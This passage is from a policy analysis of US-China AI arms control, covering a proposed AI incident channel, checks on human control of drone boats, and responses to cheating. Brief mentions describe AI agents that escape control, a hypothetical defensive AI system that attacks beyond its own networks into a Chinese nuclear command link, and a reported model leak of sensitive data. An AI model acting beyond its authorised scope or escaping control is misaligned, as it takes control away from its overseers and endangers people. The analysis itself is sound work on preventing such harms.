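The statute is the best first choice because the burden it imposes differs most between honest and dishonest governments, and it would leave US forces free in wartime. Patrol boats built to require human approval would also be persuasive, but the Navy should buy them only for peacetime missions and keep other craft for a war in which an enemy could jam every communications link. Keeping finished boats in port is a poor first step because it would be expensive for an honest government and Beijing would learn less from it than the expense suggests. It makes sense only after a rival has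 matched a less expensive step.

Congress would probably be the main obstacle to the statute. Members who distrust China may refuse to restrict American forces, and the Pentagon would seek the same exemption for missile defense that it would seek in a declaration. If Congress made the exemption too broad, a government planning to automate could easily comply with the law, and Beijing would have no reason to treat it as more than another statement.

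## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

An incident channel is an agreed line through which governments tell each other about serious AI incidents. It doesn't limit any country's forces, so a government that abuses it gains much less than one that secretly keeps a weapon it promised to give up. A government whose system causes an accident also has a selfish reason to report it truthfully. If an American system attacked a Chinese network by mistake, Washington would want Beijing to know it was a mistake before Beijing retaliated.

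The channel still depends on good faith in two ways. The caller may lie, because a government that had ordered an attack would also want its victim to believe it was an accident. Careful design can limit the damage from such a lie. The receiver may also not answer, which careful design can't prevent.

### What Washington and Beijing have settled

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel, but said almost nothing about how it would work. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details.

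Most of what the public has learned since comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent, and his descriptions vary. On September 20 he proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent*. In early October he said the talks had covered AI agents that escape control, and terrorists or criminals who use AI for cyber or biological attacks. He also said he still planned to propose a notification process, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. The White House had announced the channel a week earlier, so the presidents had apparently agreed to have one without agreeing on how to use it.

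Bessent raised the subject again on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described a direct channel for serious incidents, meant to prevent misunderstandings. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* adds that the channel would cover incidents involving each country's "superintelligence" models. This may be narrower than the September proposal, since an ordinary targeting program might not count as superintelligence.

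| Question | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scope | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents"; neither government has said whether military systems count |
| Operator | Neither government has named one |
| Triggers | Bessent says "serious" incidents; no definition |
| Response time | Bessent expects prompt notice; no deadline |
| Start date | None |
| Authentication and testing of the line | Nothing published |
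| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent expects one on evaluating advanced models before release; no date or program |

Bessent did not mention the channel in his account of the Shenzhen summit, as AsiaOne carried it.

The two militaries are negotiating separately over their memorandum on crisis communication. On November 2 and 3, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy met a Chinese senior colonel in Washington and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Russian magazine Profile's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the memorandum. If that is right, Beijing is not the main cause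 of the delay. Neither side is known to have announced a signature since.

### The design choices

Negotiators first have to decide what counts as an incident. They could define it by cause, as any serious failure of an AI system. That matches what both governments say they want to hear about, but in the first minutes nobody may know whether AI was involved. Or they could define it by effect, for example as any unexplained interference with a nuclear command system or any unintended attack by an armed drone. An officer could apply that test immediately, and it would avoid arguments over what "superintelligence" means. But it would also cover attacks by human hackers and ordinary equipment faults, which governments may prefer to keep quiet about. Letting each government decide for itself what counts would be easiest to agree on, but a government could then justify not reporting almost anything.

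The best compromise seems to be a short list of effects that require a call, with all other calls voluntary. Calls would be voluntary in a case like the one Bessent described to Brown, in which he said Kimi, a Chinese AI model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. Both governments might want to discuss such a leak, but it would not warrant an urgent call to military leaders.

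The next choice is who calls whom. Presidents have the most authority, but it takes time to brief them and find interpreters. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng know the negotiations, but neither commands forces. Military watch centers are staffed all night, but the staff may not have permission to say anything useful. A warning also has to reach the people who see the alarm. In 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia's Foreign Ministry weeks earlier. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on for the first time in an alert. For military incidents, the first message should go from one watch center to the other, with copies to the leaders' offices.

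The content of that message should be modest. Baptista and Chen of Reuters explain that a hotline of the kind Jiang proposes would let a government describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. "Accidental" is the most reassuring of these, but an officer who says it in the fifth minute may have to retract it in the fiftieth, and Beijing would then doubt the next call. An invented first message might read:

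> At 02:01 an automated US defensive system began acting against a server at the address below. We have found no order for this action and are investigating. We have told the system to stop, and its traffic should end by 02:08. We will write again by 02:15.

The message admits what the sender doesn't know, and it contains a prediction that the receiver can check.

A forged message could cause the crisis the channel is meant to prevent. Officers can ask questions quickly by voice, but AI can now imitate voices. Text is slower, but it gives translators exact words and leaves a record. Washington and Moscow chose teleprinters for their 1963 hotline, and each supplied the encryption tapes for its own messages through its embassy in the other capital. The United States and China could likewise hand over digital keys in person and use a line that shares no equipment with the networks most likely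 to be attacked. They could keep a voice line for questions after the first text.

Governments will also insist on withholding some facts. Requiring more detail would make each message more useful, but a military that had to explain how its software entered a rival's network would probably not call. A workable rule would let the caller withhold its code, its methods and the weakness it exploited, but require it to say whether the activity was continuing. The caller could openly refuse to answer a question, which would do less harm than inventing an answer. The agreement should also say that a call is not an admission of legal responsibility, though the victim could still seek compensation later through ordinary diplomacy.

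Finally, the two sides have to decide how often to test the line. American and Soviet operators tested theirs every hour, often with passages from literature. Automatic tests are cheap but show only that the equipment works. Scheduled drills show whether trained people can use it, and unannounced drills show whether those people are on duty at night and on holidays. One side could mistake an unannounced drill for a real alert, so each test message would need a marker that both sides recognize. Daily automatic tests, a monthly drill and a few surprise drills a year would check all three at little expense.

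### One incident, minute by minute

In this hypothetical case, hackers of unknown nationality have taken over a server in a Chinese commercial data center. American officers don't know that the same building also carries some messages for China's missile forces.

| Minute | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A defensive AI system flags suspicious traffic from the server | Nobody has noticed the hackers |
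| 1 | The system starts disabling the server, which its rules allow without human approval | Its code spreads to equipment that serves the missile forces |
| 3 | Analysts see that the system has acted outside US networks | The nuclear command system registers an intrusion and loses one link to its missile units |
| 5 | A watch officer orders the system to stop and sends the first message | The duty officer tells commanders that an attack may have begun |
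| 6 | The watch officer receives an acknowledgment | The Chinese watch center confirms receipt and says nothing more |
| 8 | The system's traffic stops | Technicians see the intrusion stop; commanders check radars and satellites for missiles |
| 10 | Intelligence officers watch for movement by Chinese missile units | Commanders decide whether to disperse their mobile missiles |
| 15 | A second message lists the addresses the system touched | Technicians compare the list with their own records |

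Chinese commanders have only minutes to respond because an attack on their communications could be the start of a missile strike, and a missile from a submarine might arrive in about 15 minutes. The most likely mistake at this stage is raising the alert level, rather than launching nuclear weapons. American satellites might detect China moving missiles out of their bases, and US commanders might then raise their own alert level without knowing why China had moved them.

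How much the call helps depends on how likely an attacker would be to make the same call. Suppose the commanders initially see a 20% chance that the United States ordered the intrusion. They expect 70% of governments to call promptly after a real accident, and 50% to make the same call falsely after ordering an attack. Out of 100 cases, 56 of the 80 accidents and 10 of the 20 attacks would produce a call. The call therefore lowers the estimated chance of an attack only to about 15%, or 10 of 66 calls.

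The traffic stopping on time is much better evidence. If 60% of governments would both call and stop the traffic after an accident, but only 5% of attackers would do so, the estimated chance of an attack falls to about 2%. But an attacker who had already planted hidden code might be willing to stop the visible traffic. If 25% of attackers would both call and stop it, the estimate falls only to about 9%.

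With the first set of numbers, silence would also raise the estimate from 20% to about 29%, because the commanders expected an innocent government to call. If they had expected no call in either case, silence would not have changed the estimate. A channel that both sides expect to work, but that fails during a crisis, can therefore make the crisis worse than having no channel.

The call could show that an authorized American post had sent the message, knew about the intrusion, and had made a prediction that came true, but not that nobody had ordered the operation or that no code remained in the Chinese network. The American officer might sincerely deny an order that a secret unit had received. The call would not identify the original hackers. If they seemed to be Russian, Washington would have to ask Moscow through its own nuclear-era arrangements with Russia. Chinese commanders would be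 right to trust clear radar screens more than the message, and to treat the call as a reason to wait for more evidence.

### Whether anyone would answer

The Chinese acknowledgment in the sixth minute is the least realistic part of the scenario, though US-Soviet experience gives some hope. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US carrier aircraft were flying to the ship's aid and not joining the war. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could check the message against what the aircraft did.

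The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with more routine dangers. American and Soviet warships had harassed each other through the 1960s, and in May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. In 1972 the two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to use a common set of signals, which a captain could send directly to the other ship without consulting Moscow or Washington. The navies reported incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review them.

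The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983. Dangerous encounters became less common but didn't end, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. The agreement worked partly because naval officers ran it quietly and both navies faced the same hazards. It is a better model for drones at sea, whose movements both sides can watch, than for software inside a network.

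The United States and China signed their own maritime agreement in 1998, but it set up only a series of meetings, without rules for encounters or a crisis line. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. In the first hours, American diplomats had trouble reaching senior Chinese officials. Each government blamed the other's pilot, and they never agreed on the cause. That dispute is another reason to limit a first message to what the sender can show.

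The US and Chinese defense ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. China refused to use it after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Two years earlier, Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, had complained that American calls on such lines rang endlessly in empty rooms.

Carla Freeman's explanation is that Chinese officers wait for the top leadership to settle on a response. She writes in a January 2026 article for *War on the Rocks*, which Baptista and Chen cite, that the leaders first consult the relevant parts of the party and government. An officer who answered early could contradict the position his superiors later chose, so a better phone line wouldn't help.

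China's defense ministry gave a different reason for its refusal in 2023, saying that the United States, by shooting down the balloon, had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue. By then the leadership had apparently decided to refuse. Both explanations may be true, since officials could have waited at first for instructions and then been told not to talk.

Separating the acknowledgment of a message from any explanation would partly solve Freeman's problem. Xi could approve in advance a rule that the watch center confirms receipt within two minutes, passes the message to commanders and offers no opinion. A duty officer could then follow an order instead of guessing what the leadership wants. The United States needs a similar rule, because an American officer would also hesitate to admit that a US system had entered a Chinese nuclear network unless the president had already approved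 such messages.

The remedy does not help when a government deliberately refuses to answer. The agreement could state that answering a call does not excuse the caller's conduct, which would make it less embarrassing for an angry government to answer. But Beijing may find American uncertainty useful, especially if it believes that reliable crisis lines encourage the US military to operate closer to China. Washington should therefore plan for unanswered calls and tell its own commanders not to treat silence as proof of an attack.

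### Putting the line into regular use

If a channel exists only on paper, there are usually signs before a crisis. The governments name no office to run it, or they require an appointment before each call. They test it only at agreed times, and the people who answer can't say whom they will inform. One side may use the line mainly to deliver protests. The clearest sign would be a minor incident that both governments discussed in the press but not on the channel.

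The AI channel is new, but it already shows the first of these signs. The 1963 hotline began working ten weeks after Washington and Moscow signed the agreement, which included an annex of technical details. By early December 2026, ten weeks after the September summit, neither government had announced a start date for the AI channel.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Their navies already do something like this. They met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, reviewed a year of compliance with their rules for encounters, and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Adding accidents involving drones to those topics would be easier than creating a new forum.

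But the habit is fragile. China suspended the maritime talks from August 2022 until April 2024. In November 2024 its defense minister declined to meet his American counterpart, the first such breakdown in a year, according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024). The crisis communication working group first met in October 2020, and the Pentagon calls it annual. But the Chinese defense ministry counted this November's session as only the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

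Each side could use the AI channel for low-stakes messages as well as disasters. It could give notice of exercises with drone swarms, report a stray drone that harmed nobody, or pass on a warning about a civilian model. Translators would learn the vocabulary, and officers would find out how long their superiors take to reply. The receiver would also build a record of how often the caller's first account was right, which would replace some of the guesswork in the scenario's percentages.

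Routine messages could let a rival study American reaction times. A flood of them might also bury an urgent notice, so emergencies need their own priority code and alarm. A government could also report twenty small incidents truthfully so that it would be believed when it lied about a large one. Even a caller with a perfect record should therefore have to offer something the receiver can check, such as a time when the traffic from the incident will stop.

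## Checking promises and responding to bad faith

The receiver of an incident message can check whether an intrusion stops at the promised minute. A promise to keep people in control of weapons is much harder to check, because the same weapon can often fire with or without a human decision. Kallenborn points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate by remote control. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, may switch between autonomy and remote control depending on the mission.

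Altmann, a physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack on its own. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he expects armed forces to reject software inspections as too intrusive. Even if they agreed and the inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could quickly upload a different version.

### Two boats under human control

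Two invented drone boats show how much the phrase "human control" can cover. Each navy says that an officer controls every shot.

| | First boat | Second boat |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer sees | Video, the target's track and the reason for the alert | A marker on a map and a countdown |
| Time to decide | As long as the officer needs | 8 seconds |
| If the officer does nothing | The boat holds its fire | The boat fires |
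| Boats per officer | 1 | 12 |

The second officer can only object. If four boats raise alerts at once, the officer has two seconds for each. The crew of a passing ship could not tell the two designs apart. Programmers could also change overnight what the first boat does when its officer is silent.

Requiring an officer's approval doesn't guarantee a real decision either. Israeli operators reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds checking each target that an AI system called Lavender listed in Gaza, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). Some uses of the phrase "human control" don't require anyone to be watching. An article in Just Security argues that human control starts with the code and that commanders also exercise it when they choose where to deploy a system. The article aims to involve lawyers earlier, but a government could use the same argument to claim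 control over a boat that fires without human approval. CNAS (2022) noted that some shipboard defenses already fire without a human decision.

The shared definition that Jiang wants would settle which of the two boats qualifies. It would not reveal which one a navy had built.

### How likely detection has to be

Washington can deter cheating without catching every breach. Suppose a government gains 2 points by secretly automating a weapon and loses 10 if caught. If p is the chance of being caught, it loses 10p on average, so cheating stops being worthwhile when p is above 2/10, or 20%. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the penalty.

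| Gain from cheating | Penalty if caught | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | No chance is high enough |

This assumes that the cheater keeps its gain even when caught. If detection also removed the gain, the first threshold would fall to about 17% (2 divided by 12).

Deterrence depends on the penalty the cheater expects. If Beijing thought there was only an even chance that Washington would act on proof of a breach, a penalty of 10 would count as 5, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would double to 40%. War also raises this threshold by increasing the gain from cheating, so monitoring that deters cheating in peacetime may not do so once fighting starts.

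### When inspection helps an attacker

More inspection is often not the remedy, because inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) give this explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* for why states refuse to let inspectors see everything, even though doing so could remove the fear of secret cheating. People usually attribute the scarcity of arms control to that fear.

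In their model, one state could arm and another monitors it. An agreement requires enough monitoring to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much that the second state would do better by exploiting what it learned. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would save money by limiting their weapons.

For example, suppose the chance of catching a navy cheating rises by 5 percentage points for every 10% of its bases and software that it opens to inspectors. To reach the required 20% chance of detection, the navy must open 40%. If a rival could plan a crippling attack after seeing more than 30%, no amount of inspection would satisfy both sides.

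Coe and Vaynman find this problem in different settings. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see under construction, but not air and land forces. Britain feared that inspections of those forces would expose how weak its own had become.

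The third setting, the Cold War, includes a success. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet or American missile facility at any time, but it later concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see too many American secrets. In 1987, after narrowing the inspections, the two countries agreed to ban a class of missiles. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the building was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

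Other causes, including changes of leadership, also mattered in these cases, but the argument still applies closely to military AI. Inspectors checking the code that makes a drone wait for approval may also see the code it uses to recognize ships, which a rival could use to disguise its own. China or the United States could therefore refuse an inspection while keeping its promise, as Iraq did, which makes a refusal weak evidence of cheating.

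Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies and found that agreements are hardest to reach when two conditions hold. The first is that the military version looks like the civilian one, so inspectors have to look closely. The second is that the technology is used across much of the economy and the armed forces, so a close look reveals a great deal. Agreements failed for nearly every technology that met both conditions, including drones and cyber weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe expect the same for AI. Their forecast is convincing for limits on AI in general, but less so for a rule about when one kind of boat may fire.

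In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that rivals who expect deception have sometimes risked an agreement with intensive verification when domestic politics were changing. A new leader in Washington, Beijing or Moscow might create such an opening, but the three governments do not yet have good enough methods for inspecting military AI to use it.

### Ways of checking

Ordinary intelligence gathering would provide the first clues that drones acted without human control. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions faster than a person could manage, or for hundreds of drones that adapt together to events. Wreckage can provide more evidence. A drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly acted autonomously, while one without an AI chip probably could not have. The presence of an AI chip is weak evidence of autonomy, because a drone flown by a human pilot may use one to process images.

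Investigators already trace the parts of captured drones, but it is harder to establish who made a decision. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted retreating soldiers in Libya, and the head of Turkey's defense industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way. Military drones may also destroy themselves or encrypt their data. Evidence from captured drones comes mostly from combat, so it would do little to help check a peacetime promise.

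European states have long watched one another's military exercises under agreed rules, and Altmann would extend this to uncrewed weapons. Observers can see whether an officer has time to refuse a target. But the host chooses the day, the crew and the software, and observers cannot tell whether the weapons will run the same software a week later.

Declared test procedures reveal less, because a government can describe excellent tests without running them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain that even honest results may not apply outside the places where the tests were run. A weapon tested only in temperate parts of Europe may perform badly in East Asia, even if it was trained on many landscapes.

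In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this with nuclear inspections. The 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. AI has no comparable physical signature. Researchers who study how AI models work internally cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

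The most relevant proposal would check attacks after they happen. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, put forward the idea, and Altmann's later article explains the steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. A computer turns each recording into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the recording. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code.
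3. The station sends its time-stamped code to the weapon, which stores it. This is evidence that the two were in contact and that the operator's record came first.
4. An international body collects the codes. Each military keeps its own recordings.
5. Months later, the body requests some recordings, either at random or because an attack looked suspicious, and checks them against the codes.

The recordings would distinguish the two boats because they would show what each officer saw and for how long. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record remote attacks. But a matching code proves only that nobody changed the recording later. A government could film an officer pretending to approve a target that software had already chosen, or leave an attack out of the records. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to develop and test the system and study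 ways to cheat it.

Even imperfect checks could deter some cheating. If 5% of the recorded attacks were autonomous and inspectors examined 20 at random, they would have a 64% chance of drawing at least one. If they recognized a staged recording only half the time, their chance of catching one would be about 40%, still above the 20% threshold. This check would miss unrecorded attacks. In peacetime, so few shots would be fired that inspectors would want the recording of every one.

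Altmann suggests that governments could try the system as a confidence-building measure before any treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes. Washington, Beijing and Moscow would have trouble agreeing on an intermediary. Two navies could start more simply by exchanging codes after an exercise and checking whether the recordings matched.

Much of the verification research of 2025 and 2026 is about how to check limits on the largest AI models rather than limits on military AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on general-purpose AI and mentions autonomous weapons only as a possible subject for other agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds that researchers have not yet examined many practical questions in any detail.

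*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. Governments can already inspect data centers and measure their electricity use. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it. Inspectors may soon be able to confirm roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers, because no signal can travel faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as an established but invasive method, and this timing method as a new one that isn't invasive.

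The tools a treaty would need most are the least ready. Ansari cites estimates that chips with secure built-in meters for their own computations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to monitor a data center's connection to the outside world without a processor that both sides must trust. This method produces raw evidence of computer use, which inspectors would still have to interpret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that chip monitoring cannot detect work in small, secret data centers.

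Even a perfect system of this kind would reveal little about the two boats, because their targeting software could run on a small onboard computer. It might help with large models that run in data centers and produce advice for commanders. Inspectors could estimate how much computing a military used, but they couldn't tell whether any officer had questioned the advice.

### Limiting conduct

Outsiders can see what a weapon does more easily than how it decides. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, propose informal rules that restrict dangerous military actions rather than capabilities. Governments could adopt such rules through joint or unilateral declarations, as with the nuclear withdrawals of 1991, so an American president would not need the Senate to approve a treaty. Kühn and Williams think the approach may appeal to Beijing because it does not begin with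 verifiable limits on China's nuclear forces.

For drone boats, the rules might forbid firing first in peacetime or coming within a set distance of a crewed ship. Sailors could record a breach with ordinary cameras and radar. The boat's owner would be responsible for the breach whether an officer, a fault or a hidden setting had caused it. The second boat's owner would therefore have a reason to worry about what its countdown might do, even though the rules would not reveal the countdown.

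Vaynman and Volpe also see managing behavior as a more promising path for AI, but they warn that states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. This might be tolerable after a collision at sea, but not after an AI attack on a nuclear command system. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Trump and Xi to have their governments work out how to verify the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons. Rules about conduct cannot verify that promise, because the first visible breach might be a nuclear launch.

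Kühn and Williams also raise the problem of who decides what counts as responsible. Most recent proposals have come from the United States and its allies, and informal rules can favor powerful states. Negotiators could partly avoid this problem by agreeing on a distance in meters instead of using the word "responsible". They would still have to choose the distance, and a navy that operates close to another country's coast would want a shorter one.

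### Responding to stalling and cheating

NIPP (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that the United States avoids calling out violations to protect negotiations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If China and Russia believe this, they will expect a smaller penalty for cheating.

Accusing Moscow of treaty violations has had mixed results. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defenses did not allow one. The Reagan administration accused Moscow publicly but stayed in the treaty, and Washington later warned that the radar was an obstacle to a new agreement on strategic weapons. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned. Russia denied it and deployed the missile,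 and the United States withdrew in 2019. The missile was easier to deny than the radar, which was too large to hide, and a banned setting in a drone would be even easier to deny.

An article in War on the Rocks finds that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. A breach does not always make an agreement worthless, so Washington needs ways to respond to one without leaving the agreement.

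| Response | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Match the breach with an equivalent step | The rival loses a benefit it denied to the United States | The United States might have to drop a safety rule it needs |
| Suspend some duties and say what would restore them | The rival has a way back | The pause may become permanent |
| Publicize the evidence | Other governments can add pressure | The rival may learn how Washington found out |
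| Withdraw | US forces are free to act | Meetings and inspections end, and the rival can blame Washington |

New START shows how the first two can work together. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts Russia's 2023 suspension of the treaty. Washington then stopped sending Russia much of the treaty's data, but it kept to the weapons limits and said it would resume sharing data if Russia did. This failed to bring back inspections, but it stopped Moscow from receiving that data without reciprocating.

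Matching a violation needs particular care with military AI. If a Chinese boat fired without human approval and Washington responded by no longer requiring American officers to approve fire, it would make its own accidents more likely. It could instead stop sharing test procedures or cancel Chinese visits to its exercises. Washington would have a stronger case for matching if keeping the promise had meant giving up a real military advantage.

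A government that stalls has not broken a promise, so a public accusation would be premature. American officials could ask for one small, dated step, such as naming the office that runs the incident channel, and hold back the next exchange of information until the other government takes it. If they cannot tell what a rival has done, they should ask for the records, keep their precautions in place and avoid a public charge they might have to retract. A refusal, like an unanswered call, would justify more caution but would not prove an attack.

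The United States has good reason to withdraw from an agreement when a breach creates a military danger that US forces cannot offset while complying. Withdrawal makes less sense if the United States would follow the broken rule anyway. China can apply the same reasoning to American breaches, so the two sides should agree in advance how long each has to explain an incident.

### Accidents that look like cheating

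A drone boat that fires because of a software fault looks the same from outside as one that fires because its owner secretly removed the human check. Suppose American and Chinese drones meet 1,000 times and China deliberately breaks the rules in 10 of those encounters. If American analysts identify 8 of the 10 but also mistake 5% of the other 990 for deliberate breaches, they would report about 58 deliberate breaches, of which only 8, or 14%, would be real.

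False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government may be punished even if it complies. Coe and Vaynman note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely. If cheating brings a gain of 2 points and the penalty is 10, a 5% risk of wrongful punishment would cost an honest government 0.5 points on average. The chance of catching a cheater would then have to exceed 25%, instead of 20%, to deter cheating.

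Strict retaliation can turn one mistake into a long dispute. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each government got 4 if both kept a human check and 2 if both automated. If only one automated, it got 5 and the other got 1. Under a strategy called tit for tat, each government keeps the check at first and then copies whatever it thinks the other did last. This strategy won computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod around 1980, but players in those tournaments could usually see each other's moves correctly. If Washington once wrongly concludes that Beijing has automated, it automates in the next round, Beijing copies it in the round after that, and they keep taking turns. Each then alternates between 5 and 1, averaging 3 instead of the 4 it would get if both kept the check.

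A more forgiving government sometimes keeps the check after an apparent breach. The table shows long-run averages per round if each government misreads the other 5% of the time.

| Share of apparent breaches forgiven | Each government's average if both follow the rule | A constant cheater's average against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.15 |
| One third | 3.83 | 3.10 |
| Two thirds | 3.95 | 4.05 |

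Forgiving a third of apparent breaches recovers most of what strict retaliation loses and still leaves constant cheating a worse choice than cooperating, but forgiving two thirds makes cheating the better choice. Permanent retaliation is even less suited to poor information, because at the same error rate it would end an honest arrangement within ten rounds about 64% of the time.

These results depend on mistakes being random. A rival that knew the rule could disguise its breaches as accidents, so Washington should base forgiveness on evidence. A government that reports a malfunction before anyone asks, hands over the recording and takes the boats involved out of service deserves more patience than one that blames an unexplained fault for the third time in a year. US commanders can stay on guard even when Washington forgives an incident.

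Moscow showed this kind of restraint at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis. On October 27, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, but Moscow did not treat the flight as the start of an attack. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

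### If the other side were lying throughout

Before agreeing to a measure, US officials should assume that the other government will break its promise from the first day and hide the violation for as long as possible, as Moscow did with the treaty banning biological weapons. The checklist below applies this assumption to three possible measures, and its answers are judgments.

| Question | Officer approval in peacetime encounters | Exchange of testing procedures | Ban on self-guiding drones |
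|---|---|---|---|
| What would US forces lack on the first day of a war? | Nothing, because the rule ends | Nothing | A weapon that resists jamming |
| How quickly could they recover it? | At once | They could not take back the information | Months or years |
| What would the rival have learned? | How US officers approve fire | What US testers look for | Little |
| What might US commanders wrongly believe? | That rival drones will not fire first | That rival weapons are well tested | That jamming will stop rival drones |
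| How would Washington find out? | A shooting with a missing or implausible record | Perhaps never | Wreckage from the first battles |
| What could it do then? | Publicize the breach and keep its own rule | Stop the exchange | Start production, too late for those battles |
| What would it have gained anyway? | Fewer American accidents | Perhaps fewer accidents by the rival | Some money saved |

Given these answers, the approval rule is worth having even with a government that lies. An exchange of testing procedures is worth the risk only if Washington sends material it would be willing to publish. Washington should refuse the ban unless it can reliably detect cheating before a war.

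The negotiators should not fill in the table alone, because they have an interest in reaching an agreement. Officers who would have to fight without the weapon should answer the first two questions, and intelligence analysts should answer the one about detection. They should all repeat the exercise each year, because a breach that would do little harm at first can become dangerous if commanders start to plan around the promise.
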